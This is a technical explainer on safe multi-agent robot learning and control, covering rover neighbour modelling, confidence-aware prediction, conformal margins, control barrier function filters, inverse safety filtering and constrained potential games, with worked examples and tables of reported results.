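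| Move | Mean value | Upper bound | Chance if choosing by mean | Chance if optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 2.2 | 61% | 28% |
| East | 1 | 3 | 22% | 62% |
| South | 0 | 0.5 | 8% | 5% |
| West | 0 | 0.5 | 8% | 5% |

A neighbour with ε at 0.25 would go north 53% of the time and east 32% of the time. The rover has to infer the three numbers from the neighbour's past moves, so it picks the values that make those moves most likely. If a neighbour faced this choice ten times and went north and east five times each, the best fit for ε would be about 0.64, with the temperatures held at 1.

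The work of fitting grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours, unlike the work of learning about every combination of actions. The assumed family of policies is also fairly broad, and includes the ε-greedy rule, the simple random exploration described in the first section.

As a precaution, the rover uses an upper bound on each probability, because the neighbour may value a move more highly than the mean values suggest. But the rover treats the three fitted numbers as exact. Suppose a neighbour explores at random in a tenth of its steps. Because a random choice among four moves is sometimes the greedy one, the neighbour makes the greedy move 92.5% of the time. There is a 46% chance that it makes only greedy moves in ten steps, in which case the best fit is a neighbour that never explores.

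The theorems in the paper do not cover these numbers either. They show that the bounds on the terrain and on long-run values hold with high probability, as long as the rover has visited every place the neighbour has. This condition is hard to meet with nineteen neighbours. No theorem limits the probability of a collision, so the evidence that the rover avoids collisions comes from simulations.

### The Mars and quadcopter tests

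Zhu and colleagues put twenty simulated rovers on a real altitude map of 100 square metres of Mars. They tested one rover. The other nineteen were ε-greedy learners with randomly chosen exploration rates, and they did nothing to avoid unsafe states. Each move covered 1 metre, with a random error of variance 0.1 in each direction, and two rovers collided if they came within 0.1 metres of each other. The experiment consisted of ten runs of 20 episodes, with 50 steps per episode.

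When the goal was a high reward, the rover had three competitors:

- One learner assumed that all the others moved at random.
- One received penalties for unsafe states and kept a running estimate of the others' policies on a coarse grid.
- One received the same kind of penalties and treated the positions of all twenty rovers as its own state.

The new algorithm was safer than all three competitors and earned more reward. Zhu and colleagues think that the first competitor ruled out many good routes because it assumed the other rovers could be anywhere, and that the penalties distorted what the other two learned about rewards.

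When the goal was exploration, the paper compared the new algorithm with a safe explorer designed for a single rover, which had the same terrain test but no collision test. The new algorithm was much safer and visited slightly fewer new states. The paper shows these results in graphs, but the text doesn't state how large the differences were.

The exploration result suggests that paying attention to the neighbours made the rover safer, but the 0.7 threshold is very unlikely to be the reason. Even if a neighbour is certain to aim for exactly the same point as the rover, movement errors leave them within 0.1 metres of each other only about 2.5% of the time. About fifteen neighbours would have to aim for that point before the rover's true risk of collision reached 30%. The fallback rule, under which the rover takes the least risky move, may have contributed more to its safety. These tests set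 τ to 1, which makes the return condition very hard to meet when movement errors can be large, so the rover may have used the fallback often.

In the second experiment, two quadcopters carried an item to a destination and lost it if they drifted more than 3 units apart. The partner was an ε-greedy learner that explored a tenth of the time. Over ten runs of 100 episodes, the new algorithm kept the pair safe for longer and earned more reward than the learner that treats everyone's position as its own state. Each move covered 0.1 units, but the typical error in each direction was about 0.32 units, so much of the outcome was due to chance.

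Both experiments favoured the model of other agents, because those agents were ε-greedy learners, which belong to the family of policies that the algorithm assumes, and they pursued the same reward. The experiments therefore don't show how well the model predicts neighbours that choose actions in some other way.

### How the risk adds up

A 70% chance of avoiding a collision is low for a single step, and the chance of staying safe falls with each further step. If every step only just passes the test, the rover has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of getting through ten steps without a collision, and about a one in 56 million chance of getting through a 50-step episode. The real risk is much smaller because the neighbours are usually far away, but the threshold does not guarantee this lower risk. For a 95% chance of a safe episode, each step would need a bound of about 99.9%. Even that would not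 guarantee a 95% chance, because the fallback rule accepts any level of risk if no move passes.

One can multiply the bounds in this way because each starts from the positions the rovers have actually reached. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) explain that the risk of a path planned in advance is harder to add up. Their quadcopter plans a path around a walking person and accepts it if the estimated probability of a collision is at most 1%. A person who is in the way at one moment is probably still in the way a moment later, so treating the moments as independent would overstate the risk. Fisac and colleagues instead use the risk at the single riskiest moment as their estimate for the whole path. With ten moments at 1% each, the true risk is between 1% and 10%, and their method counts it as 1%. They accept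 that this estimate may be too low because the quadcopter keeps replanning and can change course when the danger grows.

Zhu and colleagues' rover looks only one step ahead. If two rovers enter a corridor from opposite ends, and it is too narrow for them to pass or turn round, every step looks safe until they are almost touching, and by then neither has a good move left. To address this, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rover simulate several steps ahead and take the safest option.

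*Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (Mai, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does plan several steps ahead. It calculates the region each agent could be in at each future moment, given a limit on disturbances such as wind, and penalises plans in which two regions overlap. The agents revise their plans in turn until none can improve its own by more than a small amount, and Mai and colleagues prove that this takes a finite number of revisions. The method needs no model of unknown policies because it assumes that the agents' costs have a known form. The collision penalty is one of those costs, so in principle an agent could accept a greater risk of collision to reach its goal sooner.

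Zhu and colleagues also call the shared reward function a strong assumption. A neighbour that was looking for ice and ignoring altitude would seem to move at random. To address this, they suggest learning the other agents' rewards or policies directly. They also propose trying learning methods other than Gaussian processes and testing the algorithm on real robots.

### Predictions that track their own reliability

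The rover's model gives no signal when it has stopped working. It fits one set of three numbers to all of a neighbour's past behaviour, so it adapts slowly when that behaviour changes.

Fisac and colleagues had already suggested a way to handle this for robots that move among people. Their model uses the same noisy choice, with the inverse of the temperature as a coefficient. Researchers usually call this coefficient the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. If a person walks in a direction that has low probability under the model, the robot lowers its confidence, its predictions spread out, and it keeps a greater distance.

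This can happen fast. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its confident model applies, which gives a sideways step a probability of 1%, and puts the other 5% on a model in which all four directions are equally likely. After one sideways step, the robot's belief in the confident model falls to 43%, and after a second it falls to 3%. Between observations, the robot moves its belief back towards an even spread, so that old behaviour gradually counts for less.

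To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In some walks, the person stepped around a coffee spill that the quadcopter did not know about. The quadcopter that adjusted its confidence generally stayed further from the person than those with fixed high or low confidence, and it reached its goal sooner. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. The recorded people could not react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people do not react.

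Later planners have extended the idea:

- *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) has a high and a low confidence level, and the designer chooses how wide a range of human behaviour the robot should guard against at the low one.
- Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, make predictions by simulating many possible futures at once on a graphics processor. This is about 300 times as fast as a comparable method on an ordinary processor and gives 125 predictions per second. They used it to steer a real robot among several people, whereas earlier real-time demonstrations had included at most two.
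- *RCSP* (2026) describes a planner that keeps a small set of simple models for nearby agents, including ones that stand still, give way or behave aggressively. It gives more weight to the models that have recently predicted well, without assuming that any of them is true, and judges each possible command by its worst plausible outcomes. A separate safety filter deals with immediate dangers.

All these methods learn from surprises, so they can't protect against the first one. In the example above, the robot gives the first sideways step a probability of only about 2%, and if that step leads straight to a collision, the robot's confidence drops too late to prevent it.

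### Two copies of the same algorithm

Zhu and colleagues always tested one copy of the algorithm with simpler learners. They do not discuss what would happen if two rovers both ran it, but their definitions imply that the copies would violate the algorithm's assumption about other agents.

In the assumed family of policies, a neighbour's choice depends only on how attractive each move is. A reward-seeking copy behaves roughly this way when it is far from other rovers, but close to another rover it turns down attractive moves because the other might make them too. No setting of the three numbers can represent this, so the model is wrong exactly when a collision is possible.

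In a thought experiment, two copies sit on either side of the best spot on the map. Each predicts a 90% chance that the other will go there, so both stay away. After many rounds, each has seen the other repeatedly turn down the best move, and a neighbour that moves at random becomes the best fit to the data. A random neighbour would enter the spot only a quarter of the time, so the collision test gives a 75% chance of no collision and the move passes. Both copies have the same data and the same rule, so they drive in at once. The thought experiment leaves out movement errors and the extra caution in the upper bounds, and nobody has tested it on the actual algorithm.

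A related experiment in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) did put several copies of one planner together. The paper uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how other agents choose. The robot compares its predictions with what the others did in, say, 99 recorded runs, and uses the 90th smallest error as its safety margin. In a new run, the error will exceed this margin with probability at most 10%, provided the new run resembles the recorded ones.

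But a robot that adds a safety margin drives differently, and the other agents respond, so the new runs no longer resemble the recorded ones. Binny and Dixit simulated three vehicles that all used such margins. They compared a margin set once with margins recalculated over four rounds, with or without retraining the predictor each time.

| | Collisions | Predictions outside the margin (target 10%) | Runs in which the test vehicle reached its goal without any collision |
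|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Margin set once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Margin recalculated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Margin recalculated, predictor retrained | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

With a fixed margin, the predictions failed four times as often as they should have. In a two-vehicle test where only one vehicle used a margin, the margin was too wide. Only 0.3% of predictions fell outside it, although the target allowed 15%, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. One therefore cannot tell in advance whether the other vehicles' reactions will make a fixed margin too narrow or too wide.

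Binny and Dixit prove that the recalculated margin settles if the reactions are mild enough. Roughly, widening the margin by 1 metre must change the others' behaviour so little that the margin needed changes by less than 1 metre. The safety guarantee applies only once the margin has settled, and in the three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins began to change again in further rounds. In the two-vehicle test with retraining, the first round of data came from vehicles that ignored one another and often collided. These collisions were harmless in a simulator, but collecting data this way on a road would not count as safe exploration.

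### A guarantee for every round

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with the rounds before the margin settles. Their robot starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and narrows it a little at a time. Each new margin has to cover the errors measured under the current plan, plus the most that the others' behaviour could change in response to the new plan:

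new margin = measured error + κ × |new margin − old margin|.

Here κ limits how strongly the others can react. In a simulation with one test quadcopter and five others, the first margin was 8 metres, the measured error was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. If the margin shrinks, the equation gives a new margin of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates, the margin had fallen to about 1 metre.

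The guarantee covers a whole episode, so it avoids the step-by-step build-up of risk that makes a bound of 0.7 so weak. Risk still builds up from one episode to the next. In the tests, each episode had to be safe with a probability of at least 90%, with 95% confidence in the data behind each update.

In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, a reaction the predictor did not take into account. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' margins contained the pedestrian's path as often as guaranteed. When they recalculated the margin without allowing for this reaction, it almost never contained the path in the early episodes. In the quadcopter test, every method avoided collisions, which they attribute to the other quadcopters having trained together to avoid one another. Copies of one policy may therefore work well together if they have trained as a group, even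 though copies that model one another as simpler agents may not.

The robot needs a safe initial margin and a valid value of κ for this guarantee to hold. The proof that the margin settles requires κ to be below one third, so it does not cover the quadcopter test, although the margin did settle there. The other agents must also react according to a fixed rule. This is true of a pedestrian who steps back whenever the car speeds up, but not of one who begins to walk out in front of the car after learning over several weeks that it always stops.

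*When Environments Shift* (2026) gives further reasons why behaviour on the road can differ from the training data, including traffic density, visibility and social norms. A robot could avoid this problem by making no predictions and guarding against everything the others are physically able to do. According to the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), predictions allow efficient movement when they are accurate but fail if an agent departs from the model, while worst-case planning is more conservative but needs only a correct limit on how the others can move. On the Mars map, worst-case planning would leave the rover little room. If each of its nineteen neighbours could move 1 metre in any direction per step, they could reach up to 60 of the 100 square metres in one step and might reach the whole map in two.

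## Robots that learn from each other's safety corrections

A robot can also learn about the ground from a neighbour's movements. If a robot heading for a door suddenly swerves left, there is probably something on its right, and a teammate with a blocked view can infer this without receiving a message. To locate that something on a map, the teammate needs to know the rule that made the robot swerve. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation for robots that use a safety filter to correct their intended actions.

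### How a safety filter works

An action that breaks no limit now can still make a later violation unavoidable, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. A filter therefore has to act early, and many filters determine how early with a *control barrier function*, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The simplest example is the distance to a wall.

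Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays in its safe set exactly when h never decreases at the edge of the set. The modern condition applies inside the set as well. For a robot that acts in steps, it is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, the robot may use up at most half of its remaining margin in each step. If it starts 8 metres from the wall, it may be 4 metres away after one step, 2 after two and 1 after three, but it never reaches the wall. A smaller γ makes it slow down earlier. With γ at 1, the condition only forbids a next step that ends inside the wall. The condition also helps a robot that noise has pushed out of the safe set. If h is −4, the next value must be at least −2, so the robot has to head back.

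A planner or a learned policy proposes an intended action, u_nom. The filter then picks the action u that minimises

½ |u − u_nom|²

among those that satisfy the condition. Suppose the robot is 8 metres from the wall and intends to move 3 metres towards it. That leaves 5 metres, more than the required 4, so the filter changes nothing. If the robot then intends to move another 3 metres, only 2 would be left and the condition requires 2.5, so the filter shortens the move to 2.5 metres. A policy that is still learning can therefore propose anything it likes, and the filter interferes only when the margin would shrink too fast.

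### From a swerve to a position

Suppose two robots are carrying a piece of furniture, and only one of them can see an obstacle. The obstacle is a circle with a known radius r and a centre θ that the other robot wants to find. For a robot at position s, the barrier function is the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius:

h(s, θ) = |s − θ|² − r².

The observer knows what its teammate intended to do and sees what it did. The difference, Δu = u_safe − u_nom, is the correction. Since the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, the correction must point in the direction that raises h(next) fastest. In symbols,

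Δu = λ × (gradient of h(next) with respect to u), with λ > 0.

If the robot can accelerate equally well in every direction, this gradient points from the obstacle's centre towards the robot's next position. The centre must therefore lie on the line that starts at that position and runs opposite to the correction. If d is the unit vector along the correction, then θ = s_next − t·d, and only the distance t is unknown to the observer.

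The distance follows from the fact that the filter never corrects more than it has to. Whenever it corrects at all, the condition holds with equality. Writing e for s_now − s_next, this means

t² − r² = (1 − γ)(|e + t·d|² − r²),

which rearranges to

γt² − 2(1 − γ)(e·d)t − (1 − γ)|e|² − γr² = 0.

The coefficient of t² is positive and the constant term is negative, so exactly one solution is positive.

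As an example, take a robot that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), with a radius of 1, γ at 0.5 and a correction that points straight back. Then d and e are both (−1, 0), and the equation becomes

0.5t² − t − 1 = 0, so t = 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73.

The centre is 2.73 beyond the new position, at about (3.73, 0). As a check, the move exactly halves the barrier value, from 3.732² − 1 = 12.93 to 2.732² − 1 = 6.46.

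The calculation does not use the size of the correction. Whether the robot intended to move 1.2 metres or 3 metres, it would have ended up at (1, 0), and the observer would have placed the obstacle at the same point.

### What the observer has to know

Nguyen and colleagues prove that one observation is enough to determine k unknown numbers, at least locally, under three conditions:

- The obstacle is actually causing a correction.
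- The robot's controls can push it in at least k independent directions.
- The slope of h depends on the unknown numbers in at least k independent ways. (Formally, the matrix of mixed derivatives of h with respect to s and θ has rank at least k.)

Two numbers describe the centre of a circle on flat ground. A robot on rails fails the second condition because its braking shows that something is ahead, but not whether it is slightly to the left or right. For circles and ellipses of known size, the third condition always holds and the answer is unique. For other shapes, the theorem rules out other answers close to the true one, but an obstacle farther from the true one might fit the correction equally well.

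The observer must already know the obstacle's radius. A robot on flat ground can be pushed in only two independent directions, so a correction can determine the two coordinates of the centre but not the radius as well. The correction in the example fits both an obstacle of radius 1 centred at 3.73 and one of radius 2 centred at 4.45. The observer also needs the right γ. If it assumed 0.4 instead of 0.5, it would put the centre at 4.68, almost a metre too far away.

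Knowing the intended action is harder. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, every robot runs the same planner, which computes the whole team's intended movements from their current positions and shared goal. The planner ignores obstacles, and the filter handles all avoidance. Small errors in an observer's estimate of the intended action change the direction of the inferred correction. In the example, if the true correction is 0.5 straight back and the estimate is off by 0.1 to the side, the inferred centre shifts sideways by about 0.53, half the obstacle's radius. The same error would shift the centre further if the correction were weaker.

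Learning from a teammate's corrections is harder while that teammate is still learning, because the other robots need its new policy each time it changes to know what it intended. The policy may also learn to avoid obstacles by itself, which would leave the others no corrections to learn from. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation with a safety filter and a reward for proposing actions that did not need correcting. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

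### When the robots also have to keep their distance

Robots that carry something together must stay roughly the same distance apart, between D − ε and D + ε. Near an obstacle, the filter may therefore combine two pushes, one away from the obstacle and one along the line between the robots. The observer then has four unknowns: the two coordinates of the obstacle's centre and the strengths of the two pushes. On flat ground, the correction gives two equations and the barrier condition a third, so a curve of obstacle positions fits the observation.

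To choose among them, Nguyen and colleagues first solve the problem as though the obstacle were the only cause of the correction. They then look for a better answer near this first guess, x₀, by minimising

½ |F(x)|² + (μ/2) |x − x₀|²,

where F(x) measures how far a candidate x is from satisfying the three equations. They use Newton's method and prove that it converges if μ is large enough. The theorem shows convergence to a minimum of this formula, though, which need not be the true obstacle. A larger μ also keeps the answer closer to the first guess. The better evidence is a simulation in which both constraints were active. The method found the right position from most starting guesses, while a rival method had to start close to the obstacle.

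To avoid inferring obstacles that do not exist, the robots also ignore a correction if it is very small, if the distance limits alone can explain it, or if it points to an obstacle they already know about.

### One demonstrator at a time

To stay in formation, each robot must know where the others will be in the next step. It can't know this if the others are all avoiding obstacles it can't see, so Nguyen and colleagues make the robots take turns. In each step, one robot is the *demonstrator* and acts on everything it knows. The others are *learners* and react only to obstacles that the whole team knows about. The roles rotate, and every robot must know whose turn it is. Turn-taking also appears in policy learning, which the next section covers.

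The demonstrator treats an obstacle of radius r as though its radius were r + D + ε, which protects the learners before they have inferred where the obstacle is. A learner is never more than D + ε from the demonstrator, so even a learner directly between the demonstrator and the obstacle is at least r from the centre. If the radius is 1 metre and the robots stay 2 metres apart, give or take 0.2, the demonstrator keeps 3.2 metres from the centre. The extra distance also makes the correction begin early enough for the learners to use it. However, the team can pass between two such obstacles only if their centres are at least 6.4 metres apart, while a robot on its own would need only 2 metres.

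Under the paper's safety theorem, every robot always stays at least r from the centre of every obstacle, provided that the team starts in formation and far enough away. The proof has a gap because it assumes that the demonstrator avoids every obstacle, whereas in the algorithm the demonstrator avoids only those it knows. Suppose robot A knows about a pit and robot B does not. When B is the demonstrator, neither robot reacts to the pit, because B does not know about it and A is a learner. This happens in half of all steps in a team of two and, if only A knows about the pit, in nine steps out of ten in a team of ten. The proof requires every robot to have had a turn as demonstrator, but A's turn reveals the pit to the others only if A is close enough to it for A's filter to make a correction.

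Switching roles causes another problem. A learner may be as little as 1 metre from the centre of an obstacle when it becomes the demonstrator, but the proof then needs it to be 3.2 metres away. Since turns last only one step, a larger margin might fix both problems. As it stands, the argument works only while the demonstrator knows every nearby obstacle and is already far enough from each one.

### Simulations and robot dogs

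Nguyen and colleagues simulated 100 runs in which two robots crossed an area with two or three randomly placed obstacles. They compared the barrier condition with a plain filter that only requires the next position to be outside every obstacle. They also compared their inference method with *input matching*, which tries obstacle positions until a simulated filter reproduces the action the observer saw.

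| Filter and inference method | Collisions per run | False obstacles per run | Average position error | Obstacles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, new method | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Barrier condition, input matching | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.497 | 80% |
| Plain filter, new method | 5.6 | 0 | 0.002 | 19% |
| Plain filter, input matching | 6.7 | 0 | – | 0% |

Collisions depended mostly on the choice of filter. With the plain filter, the demonstrator often swerved only after the learner had hit the obstacle. The inference method had more effect on the quality of the map. Input matching added about seven nonexistent obstacles to an area with two or three real ones, yet the robots rarely collided. Even the best combination had some collisions. The average was 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which suggests that a few runs had several each.

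Teams of three and four robots also reached their goals in simulation. In another test, two teams crossed each other's path. Each team treated the other as a moving obstacle with a known top speed and increased its safety radius by the distance the other team could cover in one step. The teams never came closer than the safety threshold.

In hardware trials, the researchers tied two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots together with a rope and sent them around an obstacle and through a gap between two walls. Only the rear robot knew where the obstacles were. In both trials, the front robot inferred their positions in time to avoid them, so the method is fast enough to use on moving robots. But motion-capture cameras tracked the robots' positions, and each robot could directly observe the other's filtered action, so the trials don't show whether a robot could infer its teammate's action using its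 own sensors.

An earlier simulation, *Learning Environment Constraints in Collaborative Robotics* (Bujarbaruah, Stürz and colleagues, 2021), suggests how one robot can learn about obstacles from another's corrections. Two robots carry a rigid rod, and each uses its own position and the rod's movement to estimate the forces the other applies. The follower normally supports the leader, but it adds a push away from any obstacle it detects nearby. The push grows steadily as the obstacle gets closer, so the leader can calculate the distance from the strength of the push. If the push starts at 2 metres and would reach full strength at zero, a half-strength push means that the obstacle is 1 metre away. The leader must know the follower's exact policy, and the method handles only two robots. Nguyen and colleagues' method also requires knowing the filter's rule, but the filter can correct the output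 of any planner that the whole team shares.

### When a robot is unsure how it will move

To calculate h(next), a filter needs a model of how the robot responds to its controls. When other vehicles are nearby, it also has to predict where they will go. An error in the model or the prediction can make a filtered action unsafe. In *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) let the robot learn how large these errors are.

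They write the robot's next state as

x_next = f(x) + g(x)u + w(x),

where f and g are the known model and w is its error. After each step, the robot subtracts the model's prediction from what happened, which gives it a measurement of w. It does the same for each neighbour, whose actions it treats as an uncertain function of the neighbour's state. A Gaussian process then uses recent errors to predict the next one. The version that Cheng and colleagues use also takes account of errors that tend to occur together, as errors in different parts of a velocity might.

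The Gaussian process gives a region that should contain the next error with probability 1 − δ. Cheng and colleagues put a box around this region and require the barrier condition to hold for every error in the box. Because the box has straight sides, the calculation is fast enough to run while the robot moves.

In the wall example, a robot 8 metres away with γ at 0.5 could move 4 metres. If it might travel up to 0.5 metres further than intended, it can plan to move only 3.5 metres. If the wall is replaced by another vehicle that might come up to 1 metre closer in the same step, the limit falls to 2.5 metres. As the robot learns to predict its own motion and the other vehicle's more accurately, the box shrinks and the limit rises.

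Cheng and colleagues' barrier function also takes speed into account. It limits the speed at which the robot approaches another agent to

√(a × spare distance),

where a is an acceleration that the robot can always achieve. With a at 2 metres per second squared and 8 metres to spare, it may approach at 4 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 4 metres, which leaves half the distance unused. The proof requires the robot to be able to accelerate in every direction relative to the others. A parked car can't do this because it cannot move sideways, but a moving car usually can.

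The test consisted of 1,000 simulated runs with 3 to 12 other agents. About half of these agents drove straight for their goals without trying to avoid collisions, and the rest tried to varying degrees. With a filter that lacked the learned bounds, 15.0% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 1.5% with the new filter. The two filters kept almost the same average distance in the runs without a collision, so the learned bounds made the robot much safer with little added caution.

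The researchers set δ to 5%, but the 1.5% collision rate is a finding about their simulated agents and doesn't confirm their theorem. The theorem states that safety holds with probability at least 1 − δ, while its proof applies δ to a single prediction. The risk adds up over a whole run, as it did for Zhu and colleagues' rover, although most failed predictions are harmless because the neighbour is far away or the robot can correct its course in the next step.

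Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian errors are a strong assumption. If a pedestrian will pass either to the left or to the right, a single bell curve puts the most likely position in the middle, where the pedestrian will not be. Another weakness is that the width of the error bars depends on where the measurements were taken and on settings that the researchers fitted beforehand to simulated interactions, but not on the size of the latest errors. The robot could therefore keep mispredicting a neighbour that is more erratic than the simulated agents without becoming more cautious.

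### Newer filters

Some recent methods do not use the Gaussian assumption. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and Wu (2026) use conformal prediction to put intervals around a single agent's unknown dynamics, then check whether every state within those intervals is safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also used a barrier condition in their quadcopter test. Their margin for the other quadcopters' reactions increased the distance the filter had to maintain.

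*A Distributed Framework for Data-Driven Safe Coordination in Leader–Follower Networks* (Urkmez, Sharifi and Heshmati-Alamdari, 2026) presents a method for keeping linked robots within communication range without modelling the dynamics. A few leaders steer, and the followers react to their neighbours. A leader learns only how fast the barrier function for each link changes. It starts from a recorded situation and allows for the largest difference from the present that known limits on the rate of change permit. If the margin was shrinking by 0.2 per second in the recorded situation, and the difference could add at most 0.3, the leader plans for 0.5. Recordings closer to the present situation allow less cautious plans. As with the assumed limit on steepness on Mars, the guarantee fails if the limits are too low.

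If every robot has its own filter, whether an action is safe can depend on what the others choose at the same moment. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, consider robots that know one another's states but not their next actions, and that have only a probability distribution over their own dynamics. Each robot first looks for an action that satisfies the team's safety condition whatever the others do. If any robot finds such an action, the condition holds for the whole team. A robot that finds none stays close to its part of a joint policy already known to be safe. The robots split the permitted deviation equally, so the condition still holds if each uses its full share. They don't need to tell one another which rule they are following.

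The condition allows a small chance of failure. For a team still in its safe set, the chance of leaving it in the next step is at most e^(−βη), where β sets the team's risk aversion and η is an extra margin. A limit of 1% requires βη to be about 4.6. Lederer and colleagues set η to zero in their simulations, which makes the limit 100%, so the evidence that the filter worked there is experimental. With two to four robots, violations became rarer as β rose and more common as robots were added. The method suits only small teams, because every robot needs the state of the whole team and the computation needed to search for the others' worst actions grows quickly.

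All these filters also need a safe action to exist. Nguyen and colleagues set no limit on acceleration in their filter, but over a step of a tenth of a second, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared changes the next position by only 1 centimetre. A heavy robot moving quickly towards an obstacle may therefore have no achievable action that satisfies the filter's condition. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It tested various filters on 30 learned driving policies that were unsafe on their own, with each vehicle running its own filter. Filters that checked only the next step did not prevent every collision. Among the decentralised filters, only those that always kept a backup manoeuvre available did so, both on the training maps and on a map the policies had never seen.

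## Agents that take turns under one shared limit

The robots that carry furniture take turns as demonstrator, so only one at a time does anything unexpected. Taking turns can also help agents that are still learning their policies. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023), one agent at a time improves its policy while the others keep theirs fixed.

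Their agents share a limit on the average cost of a run, such as the expected number of collisions. The cost depends on what the agents do together, which makes the limit a *coupled constraint*. A joint policy is *feasible* if its expected total cost over a run of H steps is at most α:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ α.

Because this is a limit on an average, individual runs of a feasible joint policy can still go over it.

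The agents may have different goals, but the game must have a *potential function* Φ. This function gives each joint policy a single number that tracks every agent's incentives. Let Vᵢ be agent i's expected total reward. If agent i switches from policy πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep their policies π₋ᵢ, then

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

If a driver gains 2 by switching to another road, the potential Φ rises by 2, regardless of how the switch affects other drivers. In a team with one shared reward, Φ is the team's expected reward. A Markov game with a potential function and coupled constraints is called a *constrained Markov potential game*.

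The feasible joint policy with the highest potential is always a Nash equilibrium within the constraints, because any permitted change that benefited the agent making it would also raise the potential. But the agents usually don't know the potential function Φ, and searching all joint policies for the best one becomes intractable as the team grows.

### Two agents and one costly combination

Alatur and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two agents choose action 1 or 2 at the same time and receive the same reward. The average cost must not exceed ½.

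| | Agent B plays 1 | Agent B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A plays 1** | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| **Agent A plays 2** | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

Suppose both agents start with action 1. Either one can safely try action 2 alone any number of times. The reward falls to 2, but the cost stays at 0. If both switch to action 2, the cost is 1, twice the limit. As with the robots on the bridge, neither agent can foresee this from what it measures alone.

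The agents may also randomise. If A plays action 2 with probability p and B does so independently with probability q, the expected cost is pq and the expected reward is

3 − p − q + 3pq.

Suppose each agent plays action 2 half the time, for a reward of 2.75 and a cost of ¼. Agent A calculates that always playing action 2 would raise the reward to 3 and the cost to exactly ½, which the limit allows. Agent B calculates the same for itself. Either change alone is safe, but if both agents make it, they always play action 2 together and the cost rises to 1, which exceeds the limit.

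With independent policies, the agents do best when each plays action 2 with probability √½, or about 70.7%. They then earn 3 − 1.41 + 1.5 = 3.09 at a cost of ½.

### Why a price on the cost can fail

A popular way to enforce a limit is to penalise the agents by λ for each unit of cost and adjust λ until they comply. This *Lagrangian* or penalty method, which is also common in deep learning, turns the problem into a game without constraints. For a single agent, *strong duality* justifies this method, which means that with the right λ, the best penalised value equals the best value within the limit. Alatur and colleagues use their two-agent game to prove that strong duality can fail when agents have independent policies.

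With a price of λ, playing action 2 together earns 4 − λ, and the other rewards stay the same. The method also credits the agents with λ/2 for the cost they are allowed to incur. The best penalised value at each price is therefore

d(λ) = max(3, 4 − λ) + λ/2.

The function d(λ) is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 3.5. This minimum, called the dual value, is more than the 3.09 that independent agents can earn within the limit. Always playing (1,1) and always playing (2,2) are both optimal at λ = 1, so a team that solves the penalised problem could end up with either. The first stays within the limit but earns only 3, while the second uses twice what the limit allows.

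No value of λ makes the 3.09 policies optimal. Without the credit, they earn 3.09 − λ/2, which beats (1,1) only if λ is below 0.17 and beats (2,2) only if λ is above 1.83.

Alatur and colleagues also change the game so that the two mismatched combinations earn 3 instead of 2. Strong duality then holds, with both values at 3.5, but the method can still fail. At a price of 1, all four combinations earn 3, so the agents have no reason to prefer a feasible policy. They might choose (2,2), which breaks the limit, or each play action 2 half the time. The second policy is feasible but not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise the reward from 3.25 to 3.5 by always playing action 2.

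These examples show that penalty methods have no general guarantee here, but the methods may still work well in many games. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments with cooperative teams gave good results. In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhou and Huang also found a gap for an existing penalty method, but neither that method nor their alternative was better overall in their numerical examples.

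### A coin that both agents can see

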